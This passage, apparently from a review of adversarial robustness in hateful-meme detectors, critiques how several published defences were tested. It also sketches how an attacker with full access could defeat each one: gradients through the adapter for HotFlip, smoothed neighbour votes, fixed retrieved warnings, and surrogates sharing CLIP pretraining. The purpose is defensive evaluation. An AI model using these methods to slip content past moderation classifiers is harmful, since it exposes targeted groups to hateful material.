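| Average relative loss of accuracy, as printed | 4.9% | 2.8% | 3.9% |
| Average AUC on altered memes | 0.779 | 0.779 | 0.812 |

MemeBLIP2 is the least accurate of the three detectors on altered memes, but Tong and colleagues conclude that its adapter makes it the most robust because it has the smallest relative loss in accuracy. That loss is small mainly because the detector had less accuracy to lose, and a detector that always guessed would lose none.

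MemeBLIP2 was 2.7 points less accurate on clean memes with the adapter than without it, and 1.1 points less accurate on altered ones. The adapter therefore reduced the accuracy lost to the alterations by 1.6 points, but it still left the model less accurate on both kinds of meme. If the test set had 507 memes, as the printed accuracies suggest, MemeBLIP2 with the adapter labelled about 14 fewer clean memes and about 6 fewer altered memes correctly.

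The adapter beat plain MemeBLIP2 in only three of the twelve combinations, by 1.8, 0.4 and 0.2 points. All three involved typos or HotFlip edits. These are the two kinds of change that scramble letters, so a caption correction ought to help against them. Tong and colleagues give no results for the adapter with altered captions and clean images, the condition that would test its purpose most directly.

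### Detectors that consult other memes

Two detectors from 2025 or later compare each new meme with older, labelled memes. Their developers mainly wanted to improve accuracy and results on unfamiliar memes, but they also claim that the detectors are robust to attack.

Mei and colleagues train a vision-language model in two stages. They fine-tune it on labelled memes, then freeze it and train a small network on top that turns each meme into a list of features **g**. For every training meme, they look up a similar meme with the same label, **g**⁺, and a similar one with the opposite label, **g**⁻. The network learns to reduce

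*L* = −log [ exp(sim(**g**, **g**⁺)) / (exp(sim(**g**, **g**⁺)) + exp(sim(**g**, **g**⁻))) ]

where sim is cosine similarity. Unlike the contrastive loss in *HateProof*, this one uses the labels, and it concentrates on lookalikes such as a hateful meme and its benign confounder. The detector can then label a new meme by a vote among its nearest neighbours in a database, with closer neighbours counting for more.

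This could plausibly resist attacks if training moves a hateful meme's features far from those of its harmless lookalike, because an attacker would then have to move them further to change the verdict. But a small change to the pixels could still move the features that far, because the encoder may amplify it.

The published version, *Robust Adaptation of Large Multimodal Models for Retrieval Augmented Hateful Meme Detection*, claims in its abstract that the method is more robust under adversarial attacks than ordinary fine-tuning. The abstract gives no figure for this. The clean results that Mei and colleagues report in the earlier version indicate how large a lead the claim would need. With the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2-VL, these were the accuracies:

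| Dataset | Ordinary fine-tuning | Two-stage training | Lead on clean memes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful Memes | 78.6% | 82.1% | 3.5 points |
| MAMI | 72.4% | 79.9% | 7.5 points |
| HarMeme | 85.9% | 88.1% | 2.2 points |
| PrideMM | 75.1% | 78.1% | 3.0 points |

A lead of 3.5 points on altered Hateful Memes would therefore reflect nothing beyond the better clean accuracy.

The neighbour vote helps with unfamiliar memes. After training on Hateful Memes, the model was 52.2% accurate on HarMeme with its ordinary classifier and 81.7% with the vote. The vote used labelled HarMeme memes, so it had relevant examples to draw on. An attack poses a different problem, because the altered meme may end up among neighbours whose label is wrong for it.

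PATMD, the detector in *Fall into a Pit, Gain in a Wit*, adds written warnings to the prompt of an unmodified vision-language model. GPT-4o wrote these warnings for a large set of past memes, explaining why a model might misjudge each one, for instance by missing the irony or reading too much into a harmless joke. For a new meme, PATMD uses the warnings from the two most relevant past memes.

The robustness test used InternVL3-14B, a public model, and sprinkled the memes heavily with black and white pixels.

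| | Clean | Speckled | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-14B | 68.25% | 67.75% | 0.50 points |
| The same model with PATMD | 76.95% | 75.54% | 1.41 points |
| PATMD's lead | 8.70 points | 7.79 points | |

PATMD's lead over the plain model was larger on clean memes than under attack, although the paper presents the 7.79-point lead under attack as evidence of robustness. The speckle lowered PATMD's score by 0.91 points more than the plain model's, but this difference is about 18 of the 2,000 test memes and could be chance. According to the paper, PATMD may be more sensitive because it relies on fine visual detail to find relevant past memes.

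Another of the paper's experiments suggests how much an attacker could gain by disrupting the search. PATMD was 73.07% accurate on clean Hateful Memes when its warnings came from randomly chosen memes, so it kept more than half of its lead over the plain model. An attacker might lower accuracy further by steering the search towards warnings that make the meme seem harmless.

*Fall into a Pit, Gain in a Wit* also reports an improvement from 67.00% to 72.60% on 500 recent political memes from X. These memes were new to the detector, but nobody had altered them to fool it.

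### Attackers who know the defence

All of the measured results above come from fixed alterations, or from alterations that the researchers do not describe recomputing for the defended detector. A defence needs a harder test. For an attack on the image with a perturbation limit ε, a defended detector *f*_D resists attack on a meme only if

*f*_D(*v* + δ, *t*) = *y* for every δ with |δ_j| ≤ ε

A test that uses a fixed alteration tries only one perturbation δ. The share of memes the detector still classifies correctly is therefore an upper limit on the share it would classify correctly under the strongest attack, which could be far lower.

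The linear detector from the earlier examples shows how much a test with old perturbations can overstate a defence. An attacker with full access lowered a hateful meme's score from +1.2 to −0.37. Suppose a developer retrains this detector, and half of its weights change sign but keep their size. If the meme still scores +1.2, the old perturbation now has no effect, because half of its changes raise the score as much as the other half lower it. A test with that perturbation would make the retraining look like a perfect defence, but an attacker who recomputes the perturbation for the new weights lowers the score to −0.37 again.

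In an adaptive test, researchers assume that the attacker knows how the defence works, and they design the attack against the defended detector. The attack's design can change how robust a detector appears. Detectors with region features looked fairly robust to the two-step attack by Evtimov and colleagues, but the attack on the feature extractor did nearly twice as well.

None of the defences described here would obviously block an adaptive attacker with full access:

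- The combined defence for UNITER averages two probabilities, so the attacker can run the same calculation on the average. Faster R-CNN's choice of boxes still breaks the chain of derivatives, but it did that before anyone added a defence.
- Every part of the Text Denoising Adapter is differentiable. The gradient passes straight through it to the caption's embeddings, where HotFlip needs it.
- A vote among neighbours changes abruptly when one neighbour replaces another. A smooth vote over the whole database could stand in for it while the attacker computes gradients.
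- PATMD's search also interrupts the gradient, but a tester could hold the retrieved warnings fixed, attack the public model underneath, and then repeat the search.

Aggarwal and colleagues ran no adaptive test, and their alterations would have been the same for any detector. *Fall into a Pit, Gain in a Wit* used only speckle noise. Tong and colleagues included attacks computed from a model, but they do not say which model, and they do not describe computing new attacks for the adapter. If they used MemeBLIP2 without the adapter, their figures for the adapter measure how well attacks on the undefended detector transfer to the defended one.

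The reported results allow a very weak adaptive test, in which the attacker picks the most damaging of the tested alterations. For UNITER, the defence is both training methods combined and the score is macro-F1; for MemeBLIP2, the defence is the adapter and the score is accuracy.

| Detector and dataset | Worst score without the defence | Worst score with it |
|---|---|---|
| UNITER, Hateful Memes | 60.2 | 60.0 |
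| UNITER, MAMI | 78.2 | 73.3 |
| UNITER, HarMeme | 50.9 | 55.9 |
| MemeBLIP2, PrideMM | 68.0 | 68.8 |

On Hateful Memes, the combined defence gained 2.52 points on average but nothing against the newsprint effect. On HarMeme, the gain was larger than the average, but the score was still more than 20 points below plain UNITER's clean score of 78.5.

### Defences on top of public components

Most of these defences leave the detector's public components unchanged. UNITER gets its region features from a pretrained Faster R-CNN, and both training methods in *HateProof* change only how those features are processed afterwards. MemeBLIP2's adapter corrects only the caption's features, after a frozen encoder has produced them. PATMD changes only the instructions.

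An attacker can target a detector's public component alone, as Evtimov and colleagues did when they made a meme's image features resemble those of its counterpart. If the features matched exactly, no training of UNITER's later layers could separate the altered skunk meme from the roses meme.

Real attacks only partly match the features of the roses meme, and VILLA might help these attacks succeed. It trains the detector to treat features close to those of the roses meme as harmless too, so an imperfect copy is more likely to pass. No one has tested this on memes.

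Changing a detector's instructions is unlikely to protect it much either. The perturbations in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* usually still fooled guard models when the picture came with a new request. PATMD's warnings change the text in a similar way, although they also tell the model what to look for.

Developers could instead train the image encoder along with the rest of the detector, as with the grid-feature detectors. Those detectors were still vulnerable to perturbations made using a surrogate trained on the same memes. Attacks worked much less often only when the attacker had neither the training data nor the extractor, so a platform that kept both private might face weaker attacks from outsiders.

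But those outsiders might choose better surrogates than the ordinary image classifiers that Evtimov and colleagues used. Mamede and colleagues found that shared pretraining helps attacks transfer between deepfake detectors, so a private encoder that started from public CLIP weights would probably remain more exposed than one trained from scratch. Secrecy also doesn't make the detector itself more robust, so anyone who obtained its weights could run PGD on it directly.
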